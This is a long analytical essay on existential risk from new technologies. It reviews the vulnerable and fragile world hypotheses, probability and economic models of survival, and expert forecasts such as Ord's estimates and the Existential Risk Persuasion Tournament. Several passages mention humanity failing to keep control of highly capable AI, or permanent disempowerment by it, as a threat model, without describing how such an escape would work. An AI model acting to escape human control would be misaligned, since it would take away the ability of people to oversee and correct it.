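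The danger would seem absurd to these inhabitants until they had learned a good deal of chemistry, and then they could easily bring it about. Admiral William Leahy, an American military chief who knew a great deal about conventional explosives, made a similar mistake when he felt sure that the atomic bomb would never go off. Nielsen uses his example to warn against dismissing the vulnerable world hypothesis just because it lies outside our usual experience.

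Nielsen admits that he has made only basic checks of the chemistry. Lightning or a meteorite might also have set the planet alight long before anyone evolved to live on it. He answers a similar argument about ice-nine by saying that very few of the possible arrangements have ever occurred by chance. That reply is weaker here, because a fire needs only heat and a little oxygen. The example is best read as a sketch of how a whole civilization could overlook a simple danger.

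The sketch also illustrates Nielsen's point that an invention's danger depends on its surroundings, since a spark that is harmless on a beach on Earth would be fatal on the magnesium planet. A society can therefore sometimes make an invention safer by changing its surroundings.

Nielsen proposes the friendly world hypothesis as a rough opposite to Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis. It holds that humanity is extremely unlikely to acquire capabilities that make the end of civilization nearly inevitable, even in the semi-anarchic default condition. He deliberately did not make it an exact negation, and he thinks of the two hypotheses as ends of a continuum. As worded, both could be true. If some future technology were almost certain to kill a fifth of humanity but very unlikely to do worse, it would meet Bostrom's threshold for devastation, and civilization would still survive.

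### Whether defence catches up

Someone who believes in a friendly world may expect protection to improve along with weapons. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) models ground invasions and cyberattacks in which attackers and defenders both invest more. In these models, the added investment at first helps the attacker and later helps the defender.

In their cyberattack model, a program has N hidden flaws, and an attacker and a defender search for them independently. If the attacker finds A flaws and the defender finds and repairs D, the attacker can use A × (1 − D/N) of them on average. The table shows what happens with 100 flaws when both sides search equally hard.

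| Flaws found by each side | Average number the attacker can use |
|---|---|
| 10 | 9 |
| 50 | 25 |
| 90 | 9 |
| 100 | 0 |

When the attacker and defender both search only a little, they mostly find different flaws, so more searching gives the attacker more flaws to use. But with enough searching, the defender finds nearly all of them.

Garfinkel and Dafoe give four conditions that together produce this pattern. A fully defended point must be practically safe, and a defender who spends enough must be able to fully defend every point. When the defender spends less, the attacker must be able to find a gap, and getting through one gap must bring some success. They doubt that missile defence meets the second condition, because interceptors would get in each other's way before they could cover every path to the target. If each incoming missile meets one interceptor that works 90 per cent of the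 time, one missile gets through out of 10 and 100 get through out of 1,000, so more investment on both sides only helps the attacker.

Garfinkel and Dafoe left attacks with pathogens and terrorism for future work, and they do not discuss Bostrom's hypothesis. Their models show that offence need not keep its advantage forever. But defence against a black ball has to meet a much higher standard, since one successful attack may be enough. With 100 flaws, the average number the attacker can exploit falls below one only when both sides have found about 99 of them. A civilization would also have to survive the middle period, when the attacker does best.

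### Collapse without a black ball

All of these examples involve an identifiable danger that somebody might avoid or defend against. In *The Fragile World Hypothesis*, David Manheim argues that a civilization could also collapse under an accumulation of white and gray balls. He hypothesizes that if technological development continues indefinitely, systems will become so fragile that a shock large enough to cause complete collapse is almost certain. The EA Forum's *Fragile world hypothesis/polycrises* entry connects this with a global polycrisis, in which crises in several world systems become entangled.

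A system that depends on many parts can fail often even if each part rarely fails. If it needs 100 components, and each independently has a 1 per cent chance of failing in a given year, the chance that at least one fails is about 63 per cent. A traditional farm could get by with a family, a blacksmith and some draft animals, and could borrow from its neighbors in a bad year. A modern farm may need satellite positioning, specialized computer chips and distant servers, which may fail for all its neighbors at the same time.

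Shared dependence can also be hard to see. After the 2011 tsunami in Japan, car makers that had tried to protect their supply chains discovered that their suppliers of metallic paint all bought pigment from one factory, which had shut down.

Manheim argues that such failures could bring down civilization only if people have no simpler system to fall back on, failures are rare enough for complexity to keep growing, and the failures either spread from one system to another or share a common cause. A moderate effort to improve reliability could therefore make things worse by preventing the small failures that would have revealed the problem. The hypothesis fails if engineers learn to make every critical system resilient, as they have deliberately done with computer networks, or if society becomes rich enough to keep plenty of spare capacity. Manheim thinks the risk to farming is probably not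 yet critical.

Preventive policing would not stop this kind of collapse, because nobody has to intend it. This kind of collapse also fits poorly with the filter claim, because a civilization might avoid every black ball and still collapse, and surviving the arrival of any one invention would not end the danger.

### From conceivable to likely

Nielsen points out that nobody can test the vulnerable world hypothesis in the usual way. Someone could refute the friendly world hypothesis by inventing a cheap means of wiping us out, but that would not show that the invention was nearly inevitable. He thinks people therefore rely on intuitions from their own training. Physicists, chemists and biologists know many cases in which simple rules had startling effects, and he suspects most other people have a weaker sense of how much nature can surprise us.

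A coherent story that does not depend on impossible physics shows that a black ball is conceivable, but not how common black balls are. More stories would not show this either, because people can imagine disasters much faster than they can show that nature permits them. Someone could accept Bostrom's modest conclusion that we should not be confident there are no black balls whether they put the chance of one at 20 per cent or 90 per cent.

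## Probability models of surviving many dangerous technologies

If the filter claim is true, a civilization can last only by inventing and surviving every technology that could end it. Its chance of lasting then depends on how many such technologies there are and how dangerous each one is. We don't know either, but we can calculate how the chance of survival would vary with both.

### Multiplying the risks

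Let p_i be the probability that the i-th dangerous technology destroys a civilization that has survived all the earlier ones. The chance of surviving n technologies is the product (1 − p_1)(1 − p_2)…(1 − p_n). If each technology carries a 5 per cent risk, the chance of surviving ten is about 60 per cent, and the chance of surviving fifty is about 8 per cent.

A civilization can have a good chance of surviving endlessly many dangerous technologies if the risk shrinks fast enough from one to the next. Suppose the first technology has a 5 per cent chance of destroying the civilization, and each later one carries half the risk of the one before. The risks then add up to only 10 per cent, so the civilization has about a 90 per cent chance of surviving them all.

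If every p_i is below 1, the chance of surviving an endless series is above zero exactly when the risks have a finite sum. Because 1 − p is never greater than e^(−p), the chance of survival is at most e raised to minus the sum of the risks, which shrinks to zero as the sum grows without limit. If the sum is finite, the risks after some point in the series add up to less than one half, so a civilization that reaches that point has a better than even chance of surviving everything that follows. It also has some chance of reaching that point, since only a finite number of dangers come first and none is certain to be fatal.

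Long-run survival requires more than risks that fall toward zero. If the i-th technology has a risk of 5 per cent divided by i, the sum of the risks grows without limit and long-run survival is impossible. But the sum grows so slowly that the chance of survival is still about 69 per cent after a thousand technologies and 49 per cent after a million. The rule for infinite series may therefore have little bearing on any period people care about.

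Bostrom compares capabilities to a large but finite box, which suggests that the list of dangerous technologies is finite. In that case the sum is always finite and survival is always possible, though it may be very unlikely if the list is long.

The calculation also assumes that each danger ends once a civilization gets past it, which is wrong for state risks. Even a constant risk of 0.1 per cent a century would leave only about a 1 in 22,000 chance of surviving a million years, so the continuing risks must also have a finite sum.

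### Shared causes and protective inventions

The dangers from different technologies may not be independent, because the same institutions may have to handle all of them and one invention may change the risk from many others. Multiplying separate estimates of the chance of surviving each one ignores any such dependence.

Suppose we don't know whether humanity's institutions are good or bad at managing new technologies, and think the two equally likely. If they are good, each technology carries a risk of 1 per cent, and if they are bad, 9 per cent. The average risk is 5 per cent. If every technology carried exactly that risk, the chance of surviving fifty of them would be about 8 per cent, but here it is about 31 per cent. Almost all of that chance comes from the case in which the institutions are good. When dangers share an unknown cause, multiplying the average chances of survival makes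 a long series look more deadly than it is.

An actual failure of governance raises the risks themselves. If governance fails after the fifth of ten technologies and this raises the risk of each later one from 5 to 20 per cent, the chance of surviving all ten falls from 60 to 25 per cent.

Protective inventions reduce the risk from later technologies, and they help more the earlier they come. If the third of ten technologies halves the risk of every later one, the chance of surviving all ten rises to about 72 per cent. If it arrives eighth, the chance is only 63 per cent. Enough protection could make an otherwise infinite sum of risks finite.

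### Antidotes and a safe region

In *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* (2022), Maxwell Tabarrok argues for rapid progress on protective inventions. He supposes that every black ball has its own antidote technology. Cheap vaccines might neutralize engineered viruses. Explosion-resistant buildings, or vehicles that let people live far apart, might make easy nukes less of a threat. On this view, some orders of discovery are fatal, but no technology is incompatible with civilization in every context. A civilization would be in danger while it was still discovering technologies, but safe once it had discovered them all.

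Tabarrok concludes that research should be both wide and fast. If people draw one ball at a time, the antidote has to come out before the black ball, but drawing several at once adds another way to be safe, because the two may come out together. Speed helps if a civilization can survive for a while without the antidote. If the antidote normally arrives twenty years after the weapon, and the risk in the meantime is 1 per cent a year, the chance of disaster is about 18 per cent. Doubling the pace of all research would cut the wait to ten years and the chance of disaster to just under 10 per cent, if the yearly risk stayed the same.

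Tabarrok also considers an urn with only two balls, one black and one its antidote. Drawing them leads to either extinction or an endless future, with equal probability. Drawing nothing leads to a safe but finite future, which ends when natural processes destroy the Earth. He argues that drawing has the higher expected value, because a 50% chance of an endless future is worth more than the certainty of a finite one. This assumes that we should be willing to risk everyone's survival for a higher expected value. It also assumes that the risks remaining after the draw have a finite sum, since otherwise the future would not be endless.

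Antidotes help less than one might expect if they are drawn in random order. With ten black balls, each paired with its own antidote, the chance that every antidote is drawn before its black ball is 1 in 1,024. Drawing several balls at once helps only a little unless the number is very large. In an urn of 100 balls, drawing ten at a time instead of one raises the chance that a given antidote arrives in time from 50 to about 55 per cent. A civilization that faced many black balls would need something better, such as long periods to catch up or inventions that protect against many dangers at once.

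Tabarrok suggested that settling other planets could protect humanity from terraforming technology, which might let a small group ruin a planet's atmosphere. One reader replied that discovering a technology is not the same as deploying it. Even if people discovered both technologies on the same day, someone could use terraforming long before any settlement could sustain itself. The reader also asked whether anyone would feel safe if eight billion people discovered every possible technology tomorrow.

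Tabarrok answered that what matters is relative cost. If a virus costs $5 per infection, the antidote might have to be a vaccine that costs $1 per dose. His argument works if we define an antidote as something cheap and powerful enough to neutralize a black ball that arrives at the same moment, but this definition makes it much harder to believe that every black ball has one. Tabarrok is almost certain that every black ball does, because he estimates at most about one black ball for every 500 million white ones. That ratio is evidence that there are many candidate antidotes, but not that any of them would work. An antidote would also be no use against a physics experiment that destroyed the planet on the first try, unless the antidote came first.

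Tabarrok's safe region resembles the filter claim in that he thinks lasting safety comes after further invention. But a civilization that already has the antidote when a black ball appears has little danger to survive.

### A time of perils

Sagan's "time of perils" can be read as a prediction that these risks will be high for a few centuries and then fall to a low level. The philosopher Derek Parfit made a related claim, that we live during "the hinge of history", an unusually influential time. The philosopher Toby Ord defended a version of Sagan's view in *The Precipice* (2020). Ord thinks that humanity could become much safer if its wisdom caught up with its power.

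Thorstad (2023) argues in *High risk, low reward* that, contrary to a common assumption, a higher risk of extinction does not make reducing that risk more valuable unless something like the time of perils view is true. In the paper's simplest model, every century has the same value v and the same risk of extinction r, so the expected value of the future is v(1 − r)/r. At a risk of 20 per cent per century, the future is worth four centuries like this one, while at 0.1 per cent it is worth nearly a thousand.

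Suppose that people halve the risk for this century only. If the usual risk is 20 per cent per century, the expected value of the future rises from 4v to 4.5v. If the usual risk is 2 per cent, it rises from 49v to 49.5v. The gain is half a century's value in both cases. The more dangerous world gets a larger reduction in risk, but it has less future to save, because some later danger will probably destroy it. Even a permanent improvement may not add much. Reducing the risk from 20 to 18 per cent in every century adds only about five-ninths of a century's value.

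The result changes greatly if the risk later falls. The table shows the value of reducing this century's risk from 20 to 18 per cent, assuming the risk stays at 20 per cent for the rest of the perilous period and then drops permanently. The unit is the value of one century like the present one.

| Length of perilous period | Chance of surviving it at 20% per century | Value if later risk is 1% per century | Value if later risk is 0.1% | Value if later risk is 0.01% |
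|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 centuries | 64% | 1.6 | 16 | 160 |
| 10 centuries | 11% | 0.4 | 2.8 | 26.9 |
| 50 centuries | 0.001% | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Reducing the risk is therefore extremely valuable only if the perilous period is short and the risk afterwards is very low. Thorstad compares this to a person with a 20 per cent chance of dying each day. It makes sense to spend a lot on surviving the weekend if the danger ends on Monday, but if it lasts all year, the person will almost certainly die anyway and would do better to enjoy the time left.

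Even the low later risks in the table would almost certainly end a civilization eventually if they never fell any further. At 0.01 per cent a century, a civilization that had come through its time of perils would last another million years on average.

Thorstad questions why the risk would fall so far. Those who think the present risk is high usually blame powerful new technologies, and future technologies will presumably be more powerful still. He finds the appeal to growing wisdom too vague. One way to make it precise is to suppose that humanity becomes more united and so takes more account of everyone's safety. But if a country with 5 per cent of the world's population joined a united world, the number of people its government cared about would grow at most twentyfold. For India and China, which each have more than 15 per cent, it would grow less than sevenfold. Thorstad thinks the risk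 has to fall by much more than that. His argument seems to me to overlook part of what unity could do, because some dangers exist only between rivals. If two hostile powers merged, neither would have a reason to strike the other first, however many people each had previously cared about.

Thorstad also considers whether governments could become more patient, for example by giving future generations a formal voice in parliament, but he doubts that voters would long tolerate a government much more patient than they are. He is also unconvinced by an economic argument that richer societies will buy more safety. Harris (2023), in *Summary*, reports that Thorstad thinks settling other planets would do little against the dangers that worry people most, such as bioterrorism and misaligned artificial intelligence (AI).

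Several readers of Harris's summary replied that Thorstad had left out the main reason for expecting the risk to fall. Many people think that a highly capable AI that shared human aims could manage all the other dangers. Thorstad mentions this in a footnote but sets it aside as too large a subject for the paper. One commenter, Larks, thought this made the paper an attack on a straw man. Another, titotal, defended the omission at first but later agreed that the idea deserved more than a footnote. titotal also pointed out that such an AI would have to achieve a great deal. If it permanently halved a risk of 20 per cent per century, the expected value of the future would rise only from 4v to 9v.

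Wei Dai, another commenter, asked what could keep the risk at 10 per cent a century forever. A technologically mature civilization would have few inventions left to discover, and could build defences against the dangers it knew of. The risk would stay high only if some threat had no defence, or had one too expensive for anyone to build. Wei Dai put the chance that such a threat exists at perhaps 20 per cent. This argument is a good reason to expect transition risks to run out, and Thorstad's three arguments do not address it. It is less reassuring about state risks. A software engineer in the discussion argued that AI itself might remain a recurring danger for as long as humans were much less intelligent than the systems they were trying to control.

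Thorstad has shown that a high present risk does not by itself make reducing that risk overwhelmingly valuable. We don't yet know whether the risk will fall, which depends heavily on what happens with AI.

### Expert estimates

Ord's book gave the best-known set of figures for these risks. They are his personal estimates of the chance that each cause would lead to an existential catastrophe within about a hundred years of 2020. AlterNet's *Why this philosopher fears we have a 1 in 6 chance* (2020), Wiblin, Koehler and Harris (2020), in *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*, and *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* report the main ones:

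| Cause | Ord's estimate in 2020 |
|---|---|
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Unforeseen human-made risks | 1 in 30 |
| Other human-made risks, such as permanent dystopia | 1 in 50 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 |
| Natural pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |

Putting these into the product formula gives a total risk of about 18 per cent, close to Ord's total of 1 in 6. AI makes up more than half of it. Ord warned that each figure could easily be three times too high or too low. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* describes even this margin as surprisingly precise for such a speculative subject.

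About four years later, Ord judged in *The Precipice Revisited* that the risk from climate change had fallen and the risk from nuclear war had risen. He distinguished changes in the risk itself from changes in our knowledge of it. Countries had cut their emissions below what they would otherwise have been, which made the world safer. Climate scientists had also narrowed the likely range of warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide, from 1.5–4.5°C to 2.5–4°C, which showed that extreme warming had always been less likely than they had thought.

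The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament collected forecasts from 169 people between June and October 2022, rather than relying on one person's judgment. Some were specialists in particular dangers, and others were "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. They discussed their forecasts in teams and could win money for persuading others. Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that the median specialist put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6 per cent, and the median superforecaster put it at 1 per cent. For a catastrophe that killed at least a tenth of humanity within five years, the figures were 20 and 9 per cent. Extinction included any fall in the population below 5,000, as Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* explains.

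The superforecasters ranked the dangers differently from Ord and also disagreed with him about their size. They thought extinction from nuclear war was about seven times as likely as extinction from an engineered pathogen, while Ord thought existential catastrophe from engineered pandemics was about 33 times as likely as from nuclear war. People who gave high estimates for one danger also tended to give high estimates for the others. This might mean that the dangers share causes, or just that some people are more pessimistic.

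*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that months of debate did not change either side's views much, even though participants had an incentive to share their best arguments.

By 2025, the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* found that specialists and superforecasters had been about equally accurate. Both had underestimated AI progress. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, and superforecasters had given a 2.3 per cent chance of this happening by then, and specialists 8.6 per cent. Accuracy on the short-term questions had almost no correlation with beliefs about existential risk, so it is little help in deciding whose long-term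 forecasts to trust.

These 2020 and 2022 estimates are now mainly of historical interest, because AI has advanced so much since. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a newer project that regularly surveys 339 experts from industry, universities and policy. In May and June 2026 the panel answered questions about catastrophes that would kill more than a tenth of humanity within five years. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert put the chance of AI causing one by 2100 at 2 per cent if AI progressed slowly up to 2030, and 10 per cent if it progressed rapidly. With rapid progress, the median estimate for such a catastrophe from any cause was 15 per cent. Some respondents thought AI was becoming so entangled with other dangers that they could hardly imagine a catastrophe without it.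 If they are right, it makes little sense to treat AI, pandemics and war as separate factors in the product.

Estimates also depend a lot on who is asked. *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* polled 59 people before a meeting on existential security in February 2026. Their median estimate of the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25 per cent. People who already consider the danger serious are more likely to attend such a meeting. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) found that the audience at a Harvard event gave an average estimate of 50.5 per cent before the event began. AI researchers asked a similar question in 2023 gave an average of 16.2 per cent and a median of 5 per cent.

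Estimates also depend on how the question is worded. When the tournament's organizers surveyed the public, asking for odds instead of percentages lowered estimates of extinction risk by a factor of about a million. titotal's *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* describes a survey in which AI experts' estimates of the chance of extinction within five years ranged from 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 billion. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* concludes that governments should not rely on such forecasts at all. The estimates show that many informed people take the danger seriously, but they are much too uncertain to use as measured values of p_i.

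### From one century to every technology

Even a perfectly accurate estimate of the risk this century would not tell us whether the filter claim is true, because long-term survival also depends on the risk in later centuries. With a risk of 1 in 6, humanity would have an 83 per cent chance of surviving if this were the only dangerous century, but about a 16 per cent chance of surviving ten centuries if all were equally dangerous. A low estimate would not be enough either, since a risk of 1 per cent in every century would leave less than a 1 per cent chance of surviving for 50,000 years.

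The estimates also combine the chance that people build a technology with the chance that it destroys them. Risk Frontiers' *Ranking of potential causes of human extinction* explains that Ord arrived at 1 in 10 for AI by estimating a 50 per cent chance that someone would develop AI more intelligent than humans this century, and a 20 per cent chance that humanity would then fail to keep control of its future. The filter claim assumes that the technology is eventually invented, so the product should use the 20 per cent risk rather than 10.

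On Ord's figures, then, humanity has a 90 per cent chance of avoiding catastrophe from AI this century. That combines a 40 per cent chance that it develops the technology and keeps control with a 50 per cent chance that nobody develops it this century. People who accept the filter claim expect the second outcome to be only a delay, while those who reject it think that in some of those cases the technology might never be built. A forecast that ends in 2100 or 2120 cannot show which view is right.

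## Economic models of growth and existential risk

Economists have built models to work out whether faster invention would raise or lower existential risk, which forecasts such as Ord's do not show. The results depend mainly on whether the danger comes from living with a technology or from introducing it, and on what people do with extra wealth or time.

### Living with dangerous technology

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, start with a world with only state risk. They represent technology by a single number, A, which rises over time, and assume that the hazard rate δ depends only on A. The probability of survival is e^(−X), where X is the hazard rate added up over all future time.

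Technology passes through each level once, and the time it spends near a level is inversely proportional to the speed of advance, written Ȧ. Adding up the hazard level by level instead of year by year gives

X = ∫ δ(A)/Ȧ dA.

If the speed doubles at every level, the total hazard halves.

Suppose that at the present speed, humanity faces a risk of 0.1 per cent a year for a century and 0.3 per cent a year for the next century, and is then safe. The total hazard is 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.4, which gives a 67 per cent chance of survival. At twice the speed, each stage lasts fifty years, the total hazard is 0.2, and the chance of survival is 82 per cent. People in the faster world might well think that haste had been a mistake, because sixty years from now they would face a risk of 0.3 per cent a year, while people in the slower world would still face only 0.1 per cent.

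The result holds only if there is a safe region to reach. If the hazard never falls fast enough for its sum over time to be finite, catastrophe is certain in the long run. A temporary acceleration does not change that, but a permanent one sometimes can. For example, if the hazard is proportional to 1/A, where A is the level of technology, and A grows in proportion to time, the hazard falls like 1/t and its sum is infinite. If A instead grows with the square of time, the hazard falls like 1/t² and the sum is finite.

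In this model, permanently stopping technological progress eventually leads to catastrophe, because the yearly risk stays at its current level forever. Going backwards would not help much either. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a shock that returns the world to its condition in 1924. The yearly risk might be lower at first, but people would then live through the nuclear standoffs of the twentieth century again.

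### Introducing dangerous technology

Bostrom's urn suggests a different kind of danger, in which each draw is risky but a civilization that stops drawing is safe. To model this, Trammell and Aschenbrenner let the hazard depend on the speed of advance as well, as δ = f(A) × Ȧ^ζ. The exponent ζ (zeta) measures how sharply haste raises the risk per year. Adding up over levels of technology as before gives

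X = ∫ f(A) × Ȧ^(ζ−1) dA.

If ζ is 1, the speed of progress doesn't change the total risk, because doubling the speed doubles the number of risky experiments each year but halves the number of years they continue. If ζ is above 1, faster progress adds risk, perhaps because several new technologies are harder to manage when they arrive together than when they arrive one at a time. If ζ is below 1, faster progress still reduces the total risk.

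The real world presumably has both state risk and transition risk. Suppose that, at today's speed, crossing some range of technology takes a century, with a state risk of 0.2 per cent a year and a total transition risk of 0.05. If ζ is 2, the total hazard at v times today's speed is 0.2/v + 0.05v.

| Speed compared with today | State hazard | Transition hazard | Total | Chance of survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
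| Half | 0.40 | 0.025 | 0.425 | 65% |
| Same | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 78% |
| Double | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 82% |
| Four times | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 78% |
| Eight times | 0.025 | 0.40 | 0.425 | 65% |

The safest speed is √(0.2/0.05), or twice today's. It can't be zero while there is any state risk, because the first term grows without limit as v approaches zero. Trammell and Aschenbrenner draw this conclusion in the December 2025 version of their paper. *Strategy* (2026), from the business newsletter 2PM, quotes the passage.

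But the safest speed, though positive, may be low. If the state risk in this example were one-sixteenth as large, the safest speed would be half of today's. 2PM nevertheless concludes that slowing down usually increases the danger, but this follows only if the present speed is below the safest one.

The argument against stopping also depends on a very long time horizon. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an earlier estimate that the natural risk of extinction is below 1 in 870,000 a year. A plateau with a human-made extinction risk of 1 in a million a year would therefore be about as safe from human causes as from natural ones, and it would take about 105,000 years to accumulate as much risk as a single transition with a 10 per cent chance of extinction. In the model, extinction is certain on the plateau, while the transition offers a chance of an endless future. That is correct over infinite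 time, but it would be a strange basis for planning the next ten thousand years.

### When waiting helps

*A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* treats the launch of a highly capable AI as a choice of date, so it applies to a pause rather than a permanent stop. Waiting adds state risk but may reduce the transition risk from the launch. It improves the chance of survival as long as each further year reduces the transition risk by more than the state risk it adds. If the transition risk is 10 per cent and falls by one percentage point a year, while the state risk is 0.1 per cent a year, a five-year pause adds about half a percentage point of state risk and reduces the transition risk by five points.

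However, the transition risk does not fall just because time passes. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Gan (2026) models an AI company that divides its computing power among serving customers, research on more capable models, and safety research. Simply going slower spreads the same advances over more months, which adds state risk and leaves the transition risk unchanged. Safety research, by contrast, reduces the danger from every later model.

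Gan's scenario starts from an estimate by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that developing AI better than top human experts in 18 months would carry a 75 per cent risk of catastrophe. A company could instead put all its computing power into safety research at first and then develop its models at the original pace. Because computing power quadruples in a year, a company that started development a year late could match that pace with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and use much of the rest for safety research. In the scenario, a plan like this with a maximum delay of a year reduces the risk to 8 per cent.

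That figure depends on how productive safety research is, which nobody has measured. In Gan's scenario, a company working only on safety would halve the danger about every three months. If research were less than 57 per cent as productive as the scenario assumes, no plan could both keep the monthly risk below the chosen limit and finish within a year of the original date. The case for a pause therefore depends more on what people can learn during it than on how long it lasts.

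### Why richer societies might become safer

To explain why the hazard might eventually fall, economists have borrowed an idea from the study of pollution. Pollution often rises as a poor country industrializes, then falls once the country is rich enough to pay for cleaner air. Plotted against income, it forms an upside-down U called an environmental Kuznets curve. Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that existential risk could follow the same path, which would give an economic reason to believe in a time of perils.

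In their model, the technology level A determines how much a society could consume, and a planner chooses what fraction x of that to consume. The rest goes to safety, which includes the output lost when the planner bans a risky process. The hazard rate is proportional to A^α × x^β. A positive α means that advances in technology raise the hazard rate if x stays the same. The model also requires β to be greater than α, so that a society could become safer by holding its consumption fixed and spending all further growth on safety. If β were less than α, people could avoid catastrophe only by letting consumption fall toward zero. β must also exceed 1, so that each further sacrifice of consumption reduces the hazard rate by less than the last.

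The outcome then depends on γ (gamma), which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. When γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being. When γ is greater than 1, each doubling adds less than the one before, and well-being has an upper limit.

A planner who is making sacrifices for safety stops when the benefit of consuming 1 per cent more just equals the cost of the added danger. The benefit is proportional to C^(1−γ), where C is consumption. The cost is proportional to βδV, where V is the value of the future that a catastrophe would destroy. Setting the two equal gives

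δ = C^(1−γ)/(βV).

If γ is 2, V eventually levels off, so every doubling of consumption then halves the hazard. If γ is 1.5, consumption has to quadruple to halve it. With steady growth, the hazard falls exponentially in both cases, and its sum over time is finite. If γ is exactly 1, V keeps growing and the hazard falls like 1/t, which is too slow for the sum to be finite. If γ is below 1, the hazard settles at a constant level. So long-run survival is possible only if γ exceeds 1.

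The early part of the curve rises because a poor society has more to gain from consumption and less of a future to protect, so the planner at first accepts every new technology as it arrives. The model has no safety spending until the hazard peaks, which Trammell and Aschenbrenner admit is unappealing. They say a small change to the formula would remove this feature without altering the model's long-run results.

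They illustrate the curve with technology growing at 2 per cent a year from 1949, a γ of 1.5, and a present risk of 0.1 per cent a year. With these values, the hazard peaks about 25 years from now, and humanity has about a 65 per cent chance of surviving from now on. A sudden leap forward equal to ten years of progress would raise that chance by about 0.7 percentage points. After the peak, the hazard falls very slowly, eventually by about 0.4 per cent a year, so it halves only every 170 years or so.

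Studies of how people work and invest usually find a γ above 1. But these studies look at choices about ordinary gains and losses of income, and it is a large extrapolation to apply the same number to how societies far richer than any that have existed would make choices about extinction.

Even a very impatient planner, who cares little about the distant future, would spend more on safety as consumption grew, but would start later. Expecting faster growth also helps before the growth arrives, because a better future gives the planner more to protect now.

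The same kind of policy can change how acceleration affects transition risk. Once the planner is making sacrifices, acceleration reduces total transition risk as long as ζ is below 1 + β/(γ−1), rather than below 1 as before. The threshold is higher partly because safety in the model requires unusually little sacrifice when experiments coincide. Monitoring sewage for new diseases can protect against many laboratories at once, whereas every laboratory needs its own protective equipment. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that the formula overemphasizes protection of the first kind, which covers many laboratories at once.

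### Three versions of the argument

The first version of *Existential Risk and Growth* (Aschenbrenner 2019) divided the economy into a consumption sector and a safety sector, each with its own inventions. The hazard was proportional to C^ε/H^η, where C is total consumption and H is total output of safety. If safety affects the hazard more strongly than consumption does (η > ε), the hazard falls toward zero even when society devotes a fixed share of its effort to safety. If consumption has a somewhat stronger effect, the hazard rises at first, and people must keep moving into safety work to bring it down.

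If consumption raises risk (ε) much more strongly than safety efforts lower it (η), catastrophe is inevitable. The threshold is crossed when (ε−η)/η exceeds the percentage by which output per person eventually grows for each 1 per cent of population growth. Aschenbrenner cites a plausible range of 0.5 to 2 for that percentage. His main simulation uses an ε of 0.4 and an η of 0.3, which gives a ratio of one third, below the whole range, so survival is possible. With an ε of 0.5, the ratio would be two thirds, and catastrophe would be inevitable at the low end of the range. Nobody has measured ε or η precisely enough to show which case applies.

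In the simulation, humanity had a 19.3 per cent chance of long-run survival. Thirty years of population growth at 2 per cent instead of 1 per cent raised it to 20.8 per cent, because the economy stayed permanently larger and people turned to safety sooner. A temporary boom that left the economy no larger in the end lowered the chance of survival by 0.17 percentage points, because it raised consumption and therefore the hazard, but didn't make people turn to safety any sooner.

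The 2020 working paper kept this approach. By the 2024 version, Trammell had joined as an author, and the hazard depended on technology rather than on a separate consumption sector. It also included transition risk. According to one abstract for this version, acceleration in general typically reduces existential risk, but in the December 2024 text, the claim is limited to "sector-neutral" acceleration, which speeds up everything equally.

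The latest version of *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) concludes that the growth rate that minimizes risk is typically positive and possibly high. Below that rate, it argues, faster growth requires no trade-off between consumption and survival. The paper accepts that growth can be too fast, but it disagrees with earlier economists, who had usually treated zero growth as perfectly safe.

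### Jones and Ord

The economist Charles Jones, the most prominent of those earlier writers, argued in *Life and Growth* (2016) that as people get richer, longer life becomes more valuable to them than more consumption, so a society can do best by growing more slowly than it could. In one of his models, each new discovery carries a small chance of catastrophe, as in Russian roulette. Trammell and Aschenbrenner show that this is the case in which ζ is 1 and speed makes no difference. If γ is greater than 1, Jones's planner eventually stops developing technology.

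Jones applied similar reasoning to AI in *The AI Dilemma* (2024). According to *AI acceleration*, in the newsletter Faster, please!, he concluded that for risk-averse people, even infinite wealth might not justify a chance of extinction. Suppose a year of life is worth four times a year's consumption, as in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's example, and a society can gamble once on a permanent rise in consumption, with extinction if it loses. The table shows how strongly the largest risk worth taking depends on γ.

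| γ | For ten times the consumption | For unlimited consumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | Any risk short of certainty |
| 1.5 | 25% | 33% |
| 2 | 18% | 20% |
| 3 | 11% | 11% |

Jones found an exception if AI could make people live longer, because extra life does not lose value the way extra consumption does. If winning the gamble doubled everyone's remaining life at the present standard of living, an extinction risk of up to 50 per cent would be worth taking at any value of γ. The calculation counts only people now alive, and the result would be very different if it also counted the generations that extinction would prevent.

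A high γ therefore supports stopping in Jones's models and makes growth survivable in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's. In both, a high γ means that people would rather be safe than richer, but the models differ on whether a society that stops growing is safe.

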